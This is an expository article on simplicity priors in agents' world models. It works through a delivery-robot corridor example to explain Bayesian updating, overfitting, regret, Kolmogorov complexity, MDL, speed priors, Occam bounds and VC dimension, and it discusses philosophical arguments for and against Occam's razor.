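# Simplicity priors in world models: when they serve an agent's goals

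## Agents, world models and priors

A simplicity prior gives simple hypotheses about the world more weight than complicated ones before an agent has any evidence. It is a numerical version of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simpler of two theories that explain the facts equally well. Philosophers and scientists have mostly discussed the razor as a rule for choosing theories. But an agent such as a robot or a game-playing program uses its theories to predict the effects of its actions, and its success depends on how it then acts. Whether a preference for simple models helps such an agent achieve its goals is a question for philosophy of science, statistics and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies agents that learn by acting and receiving rewards.

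Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, and one small example is enough to introduce it.

### An agent and its environment

A delivery robot starts each working day at a junction in a building, with one parcel for one office. Two corridors lead to the office. The north corridor takes five steps, but it has a door that is sometimes shut. If the robot finds the door shut, the parcel goes back to the depot and the day's run is over. The south corridor takes ten steps and is always clear.

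The robot's control program is the agent. The environment is everything outside the agent that responds to its actions with observations and rewards. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* counts whatever the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment, so even the robot's motors and sensors belong to it. A reward is a number that represents how well things are going. Here a delivery brings a reward of 1 and everything else brings 0. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, and this robot's only choice is whether to go north or south at the junction.

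Agents usually give later rewards less weight than early ones. A reward that arrives after n steps is multiplied by γⁿ, where γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. The sum of these discounted rewards is the return, and the value of a state under a policy is the average return the agent can expect from that state. If a robot receives a reward of 1 for a delivery and γ = 0.9, a delivery after five steps adds 0.59 to the return and a delivery after ten steps adds 0.35. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, interprets the discount factor as an assumption that the interaction has a 1 − γ chance of ending at the next step, so this robot plans as if it had a one in ten chance of breaking down at every step.

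Suppose the door is open on 80% of days. Going north is then worth 0.8 × 0.59 = 0.47 and going south 0.35, so the best policy is to go north. For a more patient robot, with γ = 0.99, going north is worth 0.76 and going south 0.90, so it should go south. Going north is better when the probability that the door is open exceeds γ⁵, which is 0.59 for the impatient robot and 0.95 for the patient one. So what an agent needs to know about the door depends on its goal.

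All this makes up a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states (here the squares of floor on which the robot can stand), a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, and the rewards. The process is Markov because the next state depends only on the present state and action. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats this as a requirement on the state description, which must include everything about the past that affects the future. The robot's position is enough if the door is open or shut at random, with the same chance every day, but if the cleaners shut it every Wednesday, the state must also include the day of the week. Many agents cannot observe the whole state and have to infer it from what they have seen so far.

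### World models and planning

The robot does not know in advance how the door behaves. Its world model is whatever it uses to predict the results of its possible actions. The term has no settled meaning. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) lists predictive models of dynamics, video generators and learned simulators among the things called world models, and adopts a broad definition that covers them all. Zhu adds that a model needs to reproduce only the properties of its object that serve its purpose. A weather model, for example, can leave out most of what is in the atmosphere.

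Planning with a model means trying out actions in the model before taking one in the world. The robot's program starts from the present state, lists the actions, looks up in the model which states could follow and how probable each is, and repeats this from each of those states down to some depth. It then discounts the rewards along each path, weights them by probability, and takes the first action of the best plan. The calculation for the corridors is the same as above, 0.47 against 0.35, except that the 0.8 now comes from the model and may be wrong. Model-free agents have no explicit model and learn directly from experience which actions tend to bring reward.

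### Priors and updating

Before it has any evidence, the robot can consider many hypotheses about the door. One, the steady hypothesis, is that the door is open with probability 0.8 every day. The others are timetables that repeat every week, such as "open on Monday, shut on Tuesday" and so on. There are 32 timetables because the door can be either open or shut on each of the five working days.

A prior is the set of weights an agent gives its hypotheses before seeing any data. A simplicity prior gives simpler hypotheses more weight, usually halving the weight for each extra bit (each extra yes-or-no answer) needed to write a hypothesis down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* entry describes an early version proposed by the statistician Harold Jeffreys, in which a scientific law gets a prior probability of 2⁻ᵏ, where k grows with the complexity of its equation. Simplicity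 can be measured in several ways, which do not always agree. For the robot, assume that a timetable takes five more bits to write down than the steady hypothesis, one for each day. Halving five times gives each timetable 1/32 of the steady hypothesis's weight, so the steady hypothesis gets 1/2 and each timetable gets 1/64.

The agent updates on evidence using Bayes' rule. It multiplies the weight of each hypothesis by the probability that hypothesis gave to what happened, then rescales the weights so they add up to 1. Suppose the robot can check a log every evening to see whether the door was open, whichever corridor it took. In each of the first two weeks, the door is open every day except Wednesday. The steady hypothesis gave each week's sequence a probability of 0.8⁴ × 0.2, or about 0.08. One of the timetables gave it a probability of 1, and the other 31 gave it 0.

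| Hypothesis | Before any evidence | After one week | After two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open with probability 0.8 every day | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| Open every day except Wednesday | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| The other 31 timetables together | 0.48 | 0 | 0 |

After a week the robot still favours the simple hypothesis, although the timetable fits the record perfectly. After two weeks the evidence outweighs the five bits, and the robot favours the timetable. A simplicity prior is therefore different from a simple model, which is a single model with little detail. This robot has the prior but ends up with the detailed model. A robot that could store only one number would use a simple model even without a simplicity prior.

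The robot's choice also depends on how it uses the weights. On the second Wednesday morning, after two more days with the door open, the steady hypothesis has a weight of 0.63. A robot that acts only on the most probable hypothesis goes north. A robot that averages over both hypotheses puts the chance of an open door at 0.63 × 0.8 = 0.50. It values the north corridor at 0.30 and the south at 0.35, so it goes south.

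### Overfitting

Suppose a robot has no prior and sets the probability that the door is open on each weekday to the share of those days in the log when it was open. After one week, its probability for Wednesday is zero. That is correct if the cleaners always shut the door on Wednesdays. If the probability is actually the same every day, the robot has overfitted: its model treats an accident in the data as a regularity, and so predicts new data worse than a less detailed model would. The standard illustration, also used by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is a curve drawn through noisy measurements. A curve that passes through every point has to twist a great deal, and it follows the measurement errors as well as the underlying law.

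If the corridor door is steady and open on 80% of days, it will still be shut at least once in about two weeks out of three. Whenever this happens in the first week of data, the robot would wrongly write off a weekday. A uniform prior over each weekday's unknown probability does not prevent this error. With that prior, the estimate after w successes in n trials is (w + 1)/(n + 2), a formula that Murphy uses for slot machines with unknown payout rates. If the door was shut only on Wednesday, the estimate for Wednesday is 1/3, well below the 0.59 at which going north becomes worthwhile. Pooling all five days, as the steady hypothesis does, gives 5/7, so the robot goes north.

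### Regret

Regret measures what such mistakes cost. It is how much less an agent earns than the best policy for the true environment would have earned. Over T steps, with r*ₜ for the reward at step t under the best policy and rₜ for the agent's own, Murphy's definition comes to

Regret = E[(r*₁ − r₁) + (r*₂ − r₂) + … + (r*_T − r_T)],

where E stands for the average over chance events. The average matters. A robot that goes north for good reasons and finds the door shut has had bad luck, and bad luck is not regret.

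If the door is steady, a robot that trusts the timetable loses 0.47 − 0.35 = 0.12 every week. If the timetable is true and the robot trusts the steady hypothesis, it earns nothing on Wednesdays, when it could have earned 0.35. In this building, the robot therefore loses nearly three times as much by wrongly trusting the simple model as by wrongly trusting the detailed one. This ratio depends on the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.8, the order reverses, and the robot loses 0.11 by wrongly trusting the simple model and 0.15 by wrongly trusting the detailed one. An agent that does not know which environment it is in must also decide whether to maximize its average earnings under its prior or minimize its worst-case regret, and these aims can require different policies.

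### True, predictive and useful

The subject here is whether an agent that favours simpler models achieves its goals better. This is easy to confuse with whether simpler models are more likely to be true, or whether they predict better, but answering either of those questions does not settle it.

The literature often moves between these three questions without saying so. The philosopher Richard Swinburne, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, claims in one sentence that the simplest hypothesis is likelier to be true and that its predictions are too. Malcolm Forster, another philosopher, insists on separating probable truth from predictive accuracy, and thinks scientists mostly care about accuracy. *Reality as Simplicity* (2009) covers all three questions in a few lines. It argues that if the universe is the output of a randomly typed program, simple models are likelier to be right and better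 at prediction. It concedes that nobody has justified that assumption, but argues that simple models are still easier to store, run and use in decisions. Ease of use saves effort, but it increases reward only if the simplification leaves out nothing the reward depends on. Current engineering mixes the questions too. In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), a game-playing agent receives instructions to assume that the real mechanics are simpler than its current explanation, so a claim about truth is used to help the agent win.

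The corridor example shows that a model's accuracy can differ from its usefulness to the robot. Suppose the door is open on 80% of days but the robot's model puts the figure at 95%. The model is false and overconfident, yet the robot loses nothing, because it would go north at any estimate above 59%. Now suppose the door is open on only 30% of days, and the model correctly predicts fourteen of the fifteen moves in the two corridors but treats the move through the door as always possible. This model is excellent by a count of correct predictions, but a robot that plans with it goes north every day and earns 0.18 on average, about half the 0.35 it would have earned by going south.

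In *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023) report that in practice, higher model accuracy often does not correlate with higher returns. Lambert and colleagues named this problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They explain that the usual procedure trains the model to predict accurately and the policy to collect reward, and that the model's training does not account for what the policy will need from it. In *Mismatched No More*, Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021) call models useful if they yield good policies.

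Whether a simplicity prior meets that standard depends on the amount of data, the structure of the environment, the range of goals, and the agent's memory and computing time. One more week of data was enough to reverse the robot's weights. A prior that suits a building where cleaners keep a timetable will mislead in one where they do not. *General agents contain world models* (2025) argues that an agent needs an increasingly accurate world model as the goals it can achieve become more complex, and the dissertation *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) holds that an overfitted model is often tolerable for a single task but a serious handicap once the environment changes. By Murphy's count, the computing time for an exhaustive search grows as the product of the number of states and the number of actions, raised to the power of the depth,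 so doubling the number of states makes a search ten steps deep take about a thousand times longer.

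## What makes a world model simple

The robot's prior favoured hypotheses that are short to write down, but another measure of simplicity would have given them different weights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes elegance, the number and conciseness of a theory's principles, from parsimony, the number of kinds of things it postulates, and notes that the two typically conflict. For example, astronomers who postulated Neptune added an unseen planet but avoided complicating the laws of celestial mechanics. Measures of simplicity for world models conflict similarly.

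### Description length and Kolmogorov complexity

The description length of a hypothesis is the number of bits needed to write it down in a fixed language. The robot's language could encode the steady hypothesis as 0, and a timetable as a 1 followed by one digit for each weekday (1 for open, 0 for shut). "Open every day except Wednesday" is then 111011. Every timetable therefore takes six bits, compared with one for the steady hypothesis.

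This language can express only 33 hypotheses. A general programming language can express anything a computer can work out, and it leads to the best-known measure of simplicity. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x is the length of the shortest program that makes a fixed universal computer U (one that can run any program) print x:

K_U(x) = min {length of p : U(p) = x}.

A record of whether the door is open (1) or shut (0) on each of the 250 days in a working year is 250 bits long. If the door is shut only on Wednesdays, a program can reproduce the record by printing 11011 fifty times. If the record has no pattern, the program has to contain more or less the whole record. Most records are like this, because there are 2²⁵⁰ possible records but fewer than 2²⁴⁰ programs shorter than 240 bits, so fewer than one record in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits.

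Kolmogorov complexity is also connected with probability. Suppose someone chooses each bit of a program by tossing a coin. By the coding theorem, stated in *Binarized Neural Networks Converge Toward Algorithmic Simplicity*, the chance that the computer prints x is 2⁻ᴷ⁽ˣ⁾, up to a constant factor. No algorithm can compute K for every x, so researchers use stand-ins such as the length of a file after ordinary compression.

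### States, rules and running time

Suppose a server in the basement controls the door. Every night it takes a stored number, scrambles it 2⁶⁰ times with a short formula, and opens the door the next day if the result is even. Assume the calculation has no shortcut. The door looks random and is open on half the days of the year, although its laws are short. Two models reproduce the year's record exactly. One is a copy of the server's program, and the other is a printed calendar with one bit for each day.

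The table compares these with the two earlier models of the door. The lengths are assumptions about some general programming language.

| | Steady chance | Shut on Wednesdays | Printed calendar | Server's program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description length (bits) | 20 | 25 | 270 | 100 |
| States of the door after merging | 1 | 5 | 250 | 250 |
| Steps to predict one day | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2⁶⁰ |
| Information shared between state and dynamics (bits) | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

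The number of states measures how much the agent has to keep track of. An agent can merge two states if, whatever it does next, they lead to the same observations and rewards with the same probabilities. It can often merge more if its goal is fixed. All five weekdays merge into one state under the steady hypothesis but stay separate under the Wednesday timetable. Monday and Tuesday can't merge, for instance, because the next closure is two days away on Monday and one day away on Tuesday, even though the door is open on both days. After merging, the calendar and the server's program have the same number of states because merging depends only on what a model predicts.

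The last row measures how much the rules of the environment vary from place to place. The shared information is the number of bits that a random day and a random move, out of the fifteen in the corridors, provide about which rule applies. It would be zero if one rule held everywhere. Under the steady hypothesis, fourteen moves always succeed and one succeeds by chance, which gives 0.35 bits. Under the Wednesday timetable, only one of the 75 combinations of move and weekday is an exception, which gives 0.10 bits. By this measure the timetable is simpler than the steady hypothesis, although it is longer and has more states.

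Running time matters because a robot running a billion steps a second would need about 37 years to run the server's program for a single day. In 2002, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a speed prior that gives less weight to whatever takes long to compute. Filan, Hutter and Leike analyse it in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (2016), along with a variant that gives a program of length l and running time t the weight 2⁻ˡ/t. Doubling the running time therefore halves the weight, as adding one bit to the program does, and all the sequences that take more than t steps to compute have a total weight of at most 1/t.

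That penalty is too mild to help the robot. Over 250 days the server's program takes about 2⁶⁸ steps, so its total is 100 bits for length plus 68 for running time, or 168. The calendar's total is 270 + 8 = 278. The variant therefore gives the program a 110-bit advantage, and Schmidhuber's original prior gives it an even larger one, because that prior in effect counts every bit of length twice, as Filan and colleagues show. Yet the robot can use only the calendar. Without a calendar, it does best to treat the door as a fair coin and go south every day, which earns 0.35. With one, it would earn 0.47 on average.

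Simplicity can also be measured for a set of models. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, 2026) uses capacity, which is how easily a set of hypotheses can fit whatever data turn up. The set of all 32 timetables can fit any possible week, while the set of six timetables with at most one closure cannot fit a week with two. "Open every day except Wednesday" belongs to both sets, so capacity does not measure how simple that timetable is in itself.

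Machine learning has other candidate measures of simplicity. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) lists a function's norm (roughly, the size of its coefficients) and its smoothness alongside Kolmogorov complexity. It also describes how people tend to argue for such measures. They start from a mathematical property, call it simplicity, and use the name to suggest that Occam's razor supports it.

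### Priors and codes

Description length has a special place among these measures because every prior is equivalent to a code. In a usable code no codeword is the beginning of another, so that a reader always knows where a codeword ends. The lengths l₁, l₂, … of the codewords then satisfy the Kraft inequality:

2^(−l₁) + 2^(−l₂) + … ≤ 1.

Suppose no codeword in a binary code is the beginning of another. An endless sequence of fair coin tosses, written as 0s and 1s, begins with a particular codeword of length l with probability 2⁻ˡ. It cannot begin with two different codewords, because one would then be the beginning of the other. These events therefore exclude each other, so their probabilities add up to at most 1. *A Construction of Bayesian Networks from Databases Based on an MDL Principle* (2013) imposes this condition on the description lengths of its candidate models.

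Conversely, any prior gives a code. For each weight p, we round −log₂ p up to a whole number l. Each 2⁻ˡ is no larger than p, so they add up to at most 1, and intervals of width 2⁻ˡ fit side by side between 0 and 1. If we place the widest first, each interval starts at a multiple of its own width, so it contains exactly the binary fractions that begin with one string of l digits. That string can serve as the codeword. A weight of p therefore corresponds to a codeword of length −log₂ p, apart from the rounding. The robot's weights of 1/2 and 1/64 correspond to one bit and six bits, as in the little language above.

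So every prior is a simplicity prior in some language. Suppose the robot's builder gives the Wednesday timetable a weight of 1/2, and gives the steady hypothesis and each of the other 31 timetables 1/64. A language can encode the Wednesday timetable as 0 and the steady hypothesis in six bits, and in that language the builder has favoured the simplest hypothesis. Sterkenburg (2026) concludes in *Solomonoff Induction* that advice to weight hypotheses by simplicity is meaningless without guidance on which languages are legitimate.

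A further argument seems to give every reasoner a preference for simplicity. The weights in a prior add up to at most 1, so at most a thousand hypotheses can have a weight of 1/1000 or more, and in general at most 1/ε can have a weight of ε or more, for any positive ε. If there are infinitely many hypotheses, all but finitely many must therefore have a weight below ε. And if only finitely many hypotheses can be written in any given number of bits, then all hypotheses beyond some length have less weight than, say, the steady hypothesis, assuming it has some weight.

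But this limits only how many hypotheses can have substantial weight, not which ones do. A prior could satisfy the theorem by giving half its weight to a patternless calendar of a million days, a quarter to another such calendar, and 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ to the steady hypothesis. Nobody would call the hypotheses it favours simple. The argument also doesn't apply to an agent with a finite list of hypotheses, which can give them all equal weight.

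### Changing the language

Kolmogorov complexity is supposed to reduce this arbitrariness. The invariance theorem holds that for any two universal computers U and V there is a constant c such that

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c for every x.

This holds because U can run any program written for V if it first reads an interpreter for V. A description on U therefore needs to be longer than one on V by at most the length of that interpreter. The same is true with U and V swapped, and c is the length of the longer interpreter.

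The constant does not depend on x, but it depends on the two computers and can be arbitrarily large. Suppose V prints a certain patternless 250-day calendar when it reads a 0, and when it reads a 1 it runs the rest of the input as U would. That calendar has a complexity of one bit on V and about 250 bits on U. With a calendar of a million days, the gap is about a million bits. Sterkenburg explains that the theorem makes the complexities per symbol converge for two fixed computers as sequences get longer, but if the sequence is fixed first, the choice of computers can make the difference arbitrarily large. A robot with two weeks of records has a fixed, short sequence, and if its own actions determine what it will observe, a badly chosen computer can do lasting harm.

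The philosopher Nelson Goodman's predicate "grue" shows the same problem in ordinary words. Something is grue if it is green and first examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then. Similarly, call the robot's door "shopen" if it is open on a day before 1 January or shut on a day after that. In English, "always open" is short and "always shopen" needs a clause about the date. In a language that has "shopen" as a basic word but lacks "open", "always shopen" is short and "always open" needs the clause. Observations made before January fit both hypotheses equally well, so description length favours the one that uses the language's basic word.

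Counting states gives a clearer answer. "Always open" needs one state, while "always shopen" needs a countdown to January, because the robot's sensor registers whether the door is open regardless of the date. If the sensor registered "shopen" instead, the count would reverse. So the sensor can break the tie, but only because it determines which terms count as basic.

The wrong choice does little harm in this building. If the door stays open and the robot expects it to shut, the robot goes south on the first day in January and earns 0.35 instead of a possible 0.59. It uses the log to correct its prediction that evening.

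### Preferring the least constraining hypothesis

In *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest*, Bennett (2023) proposes judging hypotheses by weakness instead of length. Among those that fit the known cases exactly, he would choose the one that rules out least. In his formalism, a statement is a set of basic facts. Its length is the number of facts in it, and its weakness is the number of statements in the language that contain it, which is roughly the number of ways to fill in the remaining details.

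Suppose the robot has seen the door only on one Wednesday, when it was shut. "Always shut" is shorter than "shut on Wednesdays", but it allows only one of the 32 possible weekly patterns, while "shut on Wednesdays" allows 16. A rule that prefers short hypotheses picks "always shut", and Bennett's rule picks "shut on Wednesdays".

Bennett also proves that his rule is optimal if every larger task that the learner might face is equally likely. The learner knows the correct decisions for some situations and wants a hypothesis that will also hold for a larger task. Suppose N possible decisions lie outside the known task, and the hypothesis allows n of them. The chance that the hypothesis is right for the larger task is then 2ⁿ/2ᴺ, whatever the hypothesis's length. With N = 10, a hypothesis that allows six of these decisions has a chance of 1/16, and one that allows eight has 1/4.

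In Bennett's experiments on binary arithmetic, the weakest hypotheses generalised at 1.1 to 5 times the rate of the shortest ones. Bennett (2024), in *Is Complexity an Illusion?*, describes this as an improvement of 110 to 500%, but the correct range is 10 to 400%.

The proof depends mostly on the assumption that all tasks are equally likely. Under that assumption, the correct decisions in familiar situations are no guide to the correct ones elsewhere, but agents usually rely on there being such a connection. The arithmetic results are better evidence in this respect because arithmetic has structure, although they come from one kind of problem in one formal language. Planning is also a difficulty, because the robot needs a probability for Thursday to choose a corridor, and "Shut on Wednesdays" doesn't give it one.

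The 2024 paper also argues that if the vocabulary has a symbol for every possible fact, every behaviour has a description one symbol long, so good hypotheses are no shorter than bad ones. Bennett suggests that short hypotheses often generalise well in practice because vocabularies are finite, and processes such as natural selection have favoured vocabularies in which weak constraints have short names. He concedes that all this depends on accepting his formalism as a fair picture of reality.

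### Priors, restrictions and penalties

However simplicity is measured, an agent can favour it by weighting its beliefs with a prior, by using only small models, or by penalising complexity when it fits a model to data. These methods can lead to different actions.

A prior keeps every hypothesis in play, which is how the robot came round to the Wednesday timetable after two weeks.

A restriction excludes complicated hypotheses altogether. *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (2020) describes this as a popular way to prevent overfitting. A robot that can store only one number for the door will never learn that Wednesdays are different, so it will lose 0.35 every week, but it will also never mistake bad luck on a Wednesday for a weekly pattern.

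A complexity penalty lets the agent consider every hypothesis, but makes it trade fit against complexity when choosing one. Under the minimum description length (MDL) rule, the agent picks the hypothesis that minimizes the sum of its own length and the length of the data described with its help. Data with probability p under a hypothesis takes −log₂ p bits to describe. A week with one closure, on Wednesday, has probability 0.08 under the steady hypothesis, so it takes 3.6 bits. After one such week, the steady hypothesis scores 1 + 3.6 = 4.6 bits and the timetable scores 6 + 0 = 6, so the agent picks the steady hypothesis. After a second such week, the scores are 8.2 and 6, so it picks the timetable.

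Here the penalty and the prior switch at the same time, because the description lengths come from the prior. But MDL gives the robot a single model, so it goes north on the second Wednesday, while a robot that averages over models goes south. MDL and Bayes' rule can also disagree because of how the lengths are chosen. *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* gives the example of a fair coin that happens to produce only zeros. MDL with Kolmogorov complexity selects the hypothesis that the coin always gives zero, while Bayes' rule with a suitable prior selects the fair coin.

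Statisticians also disagree about how large the penalty should be. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) both penalize each adjustable parameter, but by the formulas in the Stanford Encyclopedia, BIC's penalty is ½ ln n times as large, where n is the number of observations. For a year of 250 daily observations, that is 2.8 times as large. Forster and the philosopher Elliott Sober see no real conflict, since AIC might be best for predictive accuracy and BIC for probable truth. Neither formula includes the robot's rewards.

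### The automatic Occam effect

A Bayesian agent can favour simpler models even if it gives them no extra weight in advance. For example, the robot might start by giving equal weight to two models of the door. The pooled model has one unknown probability of the door being open, which is the same every day. The weekday model has five, one for each weekday. Under both models, all values of the unknown probabilities are equally likely at first.

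In two weeks the robot finds the door shut twice, once on a Tuesday and once on a Thursday. The probability that the pooled model gave to this record is an average over all values of its unknown p:

∫ p⁸(1 − p)² dp = 1/495.

In the weekday model, a weekday with two open doors contributes ∫ p² dp = 1/3, and a weekday with one open and one shut contributes ∫ p(1 − p) dp = 1/6. The product over the five weekdays is (1/3)³ × (1/6)² = 1/972. The evidence therefore favours the pooled model by about 2 to 1.

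The evidence favours the pooled model although the weekday model can fit the record much better. With its best values, the weekday model gives the record a probability of 1/16, against 1/149 for the pooled model. But it could have fitted almost any other record well too, and its probabilities for all possible records must add up to 1, so each record gets little. If both closures had fallen on a Wednesday, the pooled model would still have given 1/495, but the weekday model would have given (1/3)⁵ = 1/243, and the evidence would have favoured the weekday model by 2 to 1.

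*It's all in your head* (Fowlie, 2026) works through an older example, Jeffreys's falling object. One law makes the distance depend on time and its square, and a rival law adds a cubic term. Four measurements favour the simpler law by about 120 to 1. Most of this preference comes from the third measurement. The first two measurements have roughly fixed the quadratic law's two unknowns, so its prediction for the third is sharp, while the cubic law's prediction is still broad.

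The size of the effect depends on what the agent assumes about the extra parameter. The figure of 120 comes from assuming that the cubic coefficient could plausibly be as large as 50 m/s³. If the agent instead assumes from the start that the coefficient is far below 1 m/s³, the two laws make almost the same predictions and the evidence favours neither. Similarly, a weekday model with a prior concentrated on small differences between days would do almost as well as the pooled model.

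Fowlie contrasts this automatic razor with a manual one, in which the agent gives simpler models a higher prior weight, as Jeffreys did. Karl Popper pointed out a logical problem with the manual version. Every straight line is also a parabola whose squared term is zero, so "the law is a line" cannot be more probable than "the law is a parabola". The usual fix is to count only the parabolas that are not lines. Fowlie agrees with the statistician Radford Neal, who thinks Bayesians need no manual razor because the automatic one already favors simpler models as far as is justified. An agent that uses both penalizes a flexible model twice, once in the prior for its complex description and once for its spread-out predictions.

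## Why a simplicity prior can improve prediction

The automatic effect depends on how the agent divides its initial weight, as Kelly (2005) argues in *Learning, Simplicity, Truth, and Misinformation*, even though it seems to favour simple models without any prior bias towards them. Suppose the robot gives a weight of 1/2 to "the door is always open" and splits the other 1/2 equally among the 31 timetables with at least one closure. If it then finds the door open from Monday to Thursday, only "always open" and "shut on Fridays" still fit, and it favours "always open" by 31 to 1. If it had given all 32 timetables equal weight at the start, these two would now be equally probable. The evidence is the same in both cases, so the preference for "always open" comes from the initial weights, and Kelly therefore regards the Bayesian defence of Occam's razor as circular.

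Other arguments for simplicity do without the assumption that simple hypotheses are more probable.

### The Occam bound

Suppose the robot's log records some facts that were known each morning, such as the weekday, the weather and the cleaners' rota, and whether the door was open that day. A hypothesis is now a rule that predicts the state of the door from these facts, and its error is the probability that it is wrong about a new day. Assume that the days are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and that new days come from the same distribution. Assume also that someone has given every hypothesis a codeword before looking at the log, in a code that satisfies the Kraft inequality. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis of L bits that is right about all m days in the log has an error of at most

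(L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m.

The proof starts with a hypothesis of L bits whose error is greater than this bound, ε. The chance that it is right about all m independent days is less than (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). For this choice of ε, e^(−εm) equals δ × 2⁻ᴸ. The chance that at least one such hypothesis fits the log is at most the sum of these chances. By the Kraft inequality, the terms 2⁻ᴸ add up to at most 1, so the sum is at most δ.

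With 1,000 days and δ = 0.05, a 20-bit rule that fits the whole log has an error of at most 0.017, and a 200-bit rule that fits it has an error of at most 0.14. To get the bound below 0.05, the robot needs about 340 days for the short rule and 2,800 for the long one. The long rule may well be perfect, but its bound is weaker because there are so many rules of that length that one could easily fit by luck. With little data, the bound is useless even for short rules. After two weeks, a six-bit timetable that fits every day has an error bound of 0.72, although a robot using Bayes' rule would already favour it.

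The proof uses the code only through the Kraft inequality, so the bound holds for any code chosen before the data are seen, even one that gives short codewords to convoluted rules. Suppose the robot's builder instead reads the log, writes a rule that lists all 1,000 outcomes, and then gives this rule a one-bit codeword. The rule is certain to fit the log, and the formula would put its error below 0.004, although it contains no information about new days. The same figure would be correct if the builder had given some rule one bit in advance and it had then fitted all 1,000 days, because a rule chosen beforehand is unlikely to fit that many days by luck.

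An agent can also consider a great many hypotheses without raising the bound much. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, point out that making a finite set of hypotheses a million times larger adds only about 20 bits to the description length of each. With 1,000 examples, that raises the bound by 0.014.

The same paper shows that the shortest fitting rule can fail when new cases come from a different distribution than the training cases. Suppose a learner has to recognise strings made of some zeros followed by the same number of ones, and trains on all strings of up to four digits. Only 01 and 0011 qualify. A rule that lists these two strings can be shorter than a rule that counts digits, so a learner that picks the shortest fitting rule may choose the list, which wrongly rejects 000111. Yang and colleagues call such a rule a shortcut.

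They also trained small language models to evaluate arithmetic expressions step by step. One model could read all of its earlier working, and the other could read only the part that belonged to the current sub-problem. Both were right at least 99.6% of the time when the working was no longer than in training. When it was 1.5 to 2 times the training limit, the model that read everything fell to 14.2%, while the restricted model stayed at 99.6%. This fits the theory, since the restricted model can't use shortcuts found in the surrounding text. But a preference for short rules may not have caused the drop, because neural networks can fail on longer inputs for other reasons.

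### The dispute over Occam algorithms

If any code will do, it is unclear what brevity contributes. This question underlies a dispute about Occam algorithms, which Anselm Blumer and colleagues defined in 1987. For some kinds of rule, finding the shortest one that fits the data is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a fast method and most computer scientists doubt there is one. An Occam algorithm may return a longer rule. If the true rule is ℓ bits long, the algorithm must quickly find a rule of at most ℓᶜmᵅ bits that fits all m examples, where c ≥ 1 and α < 1 are fixed.

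Because α is less than 1, the permitted length grows more slowly than the data, so the error bound shrinks as examples are added. If ℓ = 20, c = 1 and α = ½, the algorithm may return a rule of up to 632 bits from 1,000 examples, and the error bound is 0.44. With 100,000 examples, the limit rises to 6,325 bits but the bound falls to 0.044. Blumer and colleagues proved that any set of rules with an Occam algorithm is learnable from a reasonable number of examples.

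The philosopher Daniel Herrmann argued in 2020 that this result gives no support to Occam's razor. The proof requires the algorithm to choose from a limited number of rules, but it doesn't require those rules to be simple. An "Anti-Occam" algorithm that chose from the most complex rules would need no more data, as long as it had the same number to choose from. Kelly had made much the same point in 2005, when he argued that a learner that always picks a rule close to some very long one also satisfies the theorem.

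Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, reply that if a language can express rules at any length, there are no "most complex" rules to choose from. More importantly, they argue, Herrmann overlooks that the rules an Occam algorithm considers always include the true one, because the limit ℓᶜmᵅ is never below ℓ. An Occam algorithm therefore does not need Herrmann's assumption that any selection of rules would contain one similar enough to the truth to fit the data. A designer who picks some other limited set has to know something about the true rule to be sure the set includes it.

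The robot's choice of a shortlist illustrates both points. Suppose the robot has time to check about a million (2²⁰) rules. It could check all rules of fewer than 20 bits, or a random selection of 200-bit rules. If a rule from either list fits 1,000 days, the bound is about 0.017. But the first list includes the true rule if that rule has fewer than 20 bits, while the random selection has only a 2⁻¹⁸⁰ chance of including a true rule of 200 bits.

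Keinath-Esmail and Louis nevertheless agree with Herrmann that none of this makes simple hypotheses more credible. They defend length as a practical way to organise a search, because it starts at zero and a learner can raise the limit until something fits. They concede that any other whole-number measure with a lowest value could do the same job. So they defend searching in a fixed order, but give no reason to think that the true rule is short.

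### Sterkenburg's means-ends argument

In *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg argues from what a learner wants to achieve. The basic version, which dates from 2025, has two premises:

- To be able to trust the record of every hypothesis in a set, and so to find one that is close to the best in the set, a learner must use a set with low capacity.
- A learner should aim to have these guarantees.

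It follows that a learner should keep its set of hypotheses simple.

The premise about capacity rests on a theorem that Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis published in 1971. Their measure of capacity, the VC dimension, is the largest number of cases for which the set contains a hypothesis to match every possible pattern of answers. The 32 timetables have a VC dimension of 5, and the six with at most one closure have a VC dimension of 1. If a set has a finite VC dimension d, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the error of every hypothesis on m examples differs from its true error by at most a constant times

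√((d + ln(1/δ)) / m).

If d is infinite, no such guarantee holds for all distributions.

Unlike description length, the VC dimension of a set of hypotheses doesn't depend on the language used to express them. But it can differ from ordinary ideas of simplicity. Sine curves with one adjustable parameter have an infinite VC dimension, while a set of three very complicated hypotheses has a very small one.

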